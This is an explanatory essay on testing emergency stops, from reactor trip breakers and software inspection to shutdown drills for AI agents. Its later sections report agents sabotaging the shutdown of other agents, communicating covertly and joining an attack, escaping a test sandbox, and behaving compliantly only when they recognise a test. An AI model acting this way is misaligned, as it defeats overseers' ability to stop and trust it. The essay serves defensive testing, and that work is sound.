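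NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) required owners of other reactors with this kind of arrangement to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. NRC's *Issue 75* also lists independent tests of the different trip devices among the required actions. When the NRC reviewed records from 1986 to early 1991, it found several cases in which one device had failed, but only one in which both had failed to open a breaker. This is good evidence that the changes as a whole worked, but it doesn't show how much was due to the wiring and how much to the tests.

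### Checking the code at Darlington and Sizewell B

Later reactors used software to decide when to shut down. Engineers can test such a program by giving it inputs and observing its outputs, and they can also check its code against the plant's requirements.

The Darlington station in Ontario has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the reactor and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each had its own program. In the late 1980s the Canadian regulator was not satisfied that testing and ordinary review had shown the programs were safe, and David Parnas, a software engineer who advised it, proposed a more systematic inspection.

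One team rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of conditions. A second team derived similar tables from the code, and a third compared the two sets and had to account for every difference. If the tank's owner had used this method, the first table would have had a row for a pump that has run for more than 30 minutes. The second would have shown that the program tests whether the current minute of the day minus the starting minute exceeds 30. These conditions give different results after midnight, so the comparison would have exposed the fault even if nobody had thought to test at that hour.

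Darlington's two programs together probably had no more than about 20,000 lines, yet the inspection took tens of person-years and contributed to a delay in licensing the first reactor. Canadian rules allowed each shutdown system to be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. The regulator let the reactor operate but wanted the software redesigned so that later changes would be easier to check.

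The main protection software at Sizewell B, which began operating in England in 1995, was several times larger, at about 100,000 lines. Analysts used a tool called MALPAS to compare its procedures with their specifications. Others compared the machine code with the source code, in case the compiler had introduced an error. The effort probably took a few hundred person-years. The designers first hoped to claim that the software would fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the safety case eventually relied on a claim of 1 in 1,000, with a separate hard-wired system providing the rest of the protection.

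Three thousand well-chosen tests could support the same figure with far less work. The inspections were still useful, because they covered combinations of conditions that the tests might never include, and testers can never be sure they chose the right tests. But the modest claims suggest that neither regulator thought checking the code had made it perfect. The effort involved is also a good reason to keep a stop small, since few companies will spend tens of person-years checking one.

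### Does the halting problem rule out proof?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a program H could decide this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

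In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar argument to conclude that no procedure can decide in every case whether a superintelligent AI will harm people. It may still be possible to prove that a particular stop will work.

Turing proved that no single method can determine whether every program will halt. Engineers can still prove that a particular program halts, and they routinely do. For example, a loop that counts down from 60 and ends at zero must halt, because the number falls by one each time round. To check the tank's time limit, a tester could calculate what the program does 31 minutes after each of the 1,440 possible starting minutes, which would expose the midnight fault.

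An external timer can cut off an agent without having to predict whether the agent will halt. Suppose the timer counts down from 60 to 0, one step per second. A valid renewal resets the count to 60, and the stop button sets it to 0. At 0, the timer cuts the agent's access and ignores further renewals. The count has 61 possible values, and in any second a renewal may or may not arrive and the button may or may not be pressed, which gives 61 × 2 × 2 = 244 cases. A designer can check them all in an afternoon. If the renewals end, the count reaches 0 within 60 seconds, whatever the agent is computing.

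Undecidability still matters if the stop waits for the agent to finish cleanly. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary script the agent has written will ever finish, so the stop needs a time limit after which it cuts the agent off anyway. The proof also covers only the timer's logic, so the owner has to test for welded contacts or a second route to the internet, either of which could still defeat the stop.

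### Triggering a stop and taking effect

SpaceX's first full Starship rocket lost control a few minutes after launch on 20 April 2023. Its automatic flight safety system fired explosive charges to destroy the rocket, but the rocket tumbled for about 40 more seconds before it broke up. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the second flight.

Those 40 seconds mattered because such a system exists to keep a stray rocket from reaching people. The system would have passed a test that checked only whether the command arrived and the charges fired. The test should measure the time from the command to the break-up of the rocket. For the saw blade, it should measure the time until the blade is still, and for the water tank, the time until the level stops rising.

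An agent's stop time is the moment of its last effect on another system. A dashboard may show "stopped" as soon as the harness acknowledges the command, but a deleted key can keep working for 20 minutes and a queued payment can still go out. The tester should therefore take the stop time from the bank's or the order system's records.

### A test plan for agents

ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) is a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes from the system to a person and what that requires, how to respond to uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all this. It is a useful checklist because a test that checks only the final state can miss a dangerous handover. But the safe state and the time available depend on how the system is used, so its owner still has to decide what counts as passing.

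In 2026 several writers proposed more concrete exercises. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has lost access to every system and ceased all activity. It recommends withholding system access until agents pass. Tsipursky describes how to run such a drill in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. The tester then checks independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the sub-agents have ended and the logs record what happened.

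For the company with 200 order-handling agents, a gateway that can block them within ten seconds and credentials that last five minutes, a reasonable pass mark would be:

- The order system accepts no action from the agents later than ten seconds after the command.
- No credential that the agents held works after five minutes.
- After ten minutes no agent, script or sub-agent is running, and none restarts during the next hour.
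- Staff can account for every order that was in progress.

The stop has to meet all four requirements, and the evidence has to come from records that the agents cannot change. The company should repeat the drill in the conditions most likely to defeat the stop:

| Condition | What the tester does | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Stops all the agents at the busiest hour, with scripts and sub-agents running | The stop command waits behind other traffic, or the gateway slows down |
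| Network cut | Disconnects some servers from the control program, then orders the stop | Disconnected agents keep working after their permits should have expired |
| Several agents | Stops one agent while others depend on it, then stops them all | Another agent takes over the task, starts a replacement or interferes |
| After an update | Repeats a fixed set of drills after any change to the model, harness, tools or permissions | The agents have gained an account or a connection that the stop does not cover |

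The network test should include the link between the agent and its model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut agents off from the infrastructure running their models as well as from the network, Gulf News reports. The tester should cut each link separately, as at Salem, because a drill that uses every cut-off point at once can succeed even if most of them are broken.

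Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Homeland Security Newswire cites METR's finding that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study published in September, tested whether agents interfere when somebody tries to stop another agent. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the study covered 17 models and found interference in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. These were controlled experiments, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work, but the difference is large enough to justify shutdown drills with whole teams of agents.

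The number of drills needed depends on what the company wants to claim. A run of 299 passes would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, but only for the mixture of conditions in the tests. If 15 of the 299 drills were run with the network cut, those 15 passes support only a failure rate below about 18 per cent in that condition. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100 for each of the four conditions separately, the company needs 4 × 299 = 1,196 drills. It can automate most of them on a copy of the system, with simulated orders.

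An update weakens the evidence from earlier drills, and few companies could repeat 1,196 drills every week. If the gateway and its settings have not changed, its record still counts. This is another advantage of keeping the stop separate from the agent. The company can then run perhaps 20 drills after each update. Twenty passes show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent, so the drills will detect a stop that the update has broken completely but will probably miss an occasional fault.

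Testers should record the slowest stop as well as the average. If 99 drills take four seconds and one takes three minutes, the average is under six seconds, but the agents could take 3,600 actions during the slow one. Testers should also count false stops.

Some drills need to test staff without warning them. The tester triggers a realistic alert and times how long staff take to notice it, decide and give the command. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes that a stop has to succeed within the time the operation allows, across all delegated processes, and that staff must be able to carry on essential work without the AI. It reports that during a test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute isolated the relevant machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. An hour may have been fast enough for that test, but the 200 order-handling agents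 would take 72,000 actions in that time.

An outside tester can be useful because the people who built a stop tend to test the failures they designed it for. In a September 2026 order, California's governor asked for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models, with independent and continuing verification that they work, Financial Express reports. Repeated checks make sense even if the equipment never wears out, because keys expire, staff leave and network rules change. If such changes disable a stop once every two years on average, the chance that it fails when needed averages about 2 per cent with monthly drills and about 0.5 per cent with weekly ones.

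### Agents that may recognise a test

The count of 2,995 is valid only if the stop behaves in tests as it does in use. An AI agent, unlike a relay, may be able to tell the difference. In the stop-request experiments by Biyani and colleagues, other AI models judged most of the test tasks to be obvious tests. If an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always complies in those, only about 300 of the 2,995 passes are informative, which supports a claim of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The tester cannot reliably tell how many tests the agent recognised.

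The problem affects evidence that the agents obey a request to stop much more than evidence that an independent cut-off works. To test the cut-off, the company can replace the agents with an ordinary program that holds the same credentials, keeps sending simulated orders and ignores every request to stop. The result then doesn't depend on what any model recognises. The program can also try to renew its own permit, start copies of itself and change the stop's settings.

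Such a program tries only the tricks its author thought of. A tougher test is to give a capable model the task of staying active and let it look for weaknesses in a copy of the system. The copy must have no route to real accounts or the internet, and the tester should check this before starting, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them.

The company can test whether real agents comply by stopping a few of them at random moments during ordinary work, using the same message and channel as in an emergency. These drills give the agents fewer clues that they are being tested than an artificial task does, and a pause of a minute or two disrupts order handling very little. If agents comply noticeably less often in live drills than in the laboratory, the company should use the compliance rate from the drills. Three hundred live drills without a refusal would support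 a claim that agents doing that kind of work refuse at most 1 in 100 stops.

An agent that complied in every drill could still weaken the stop mechanism between drills. The company should therefore check the mechanism's code, settings and list of authorised accounts against a protected copy every day, and treat any unexplained change as a reason to pause the agents.
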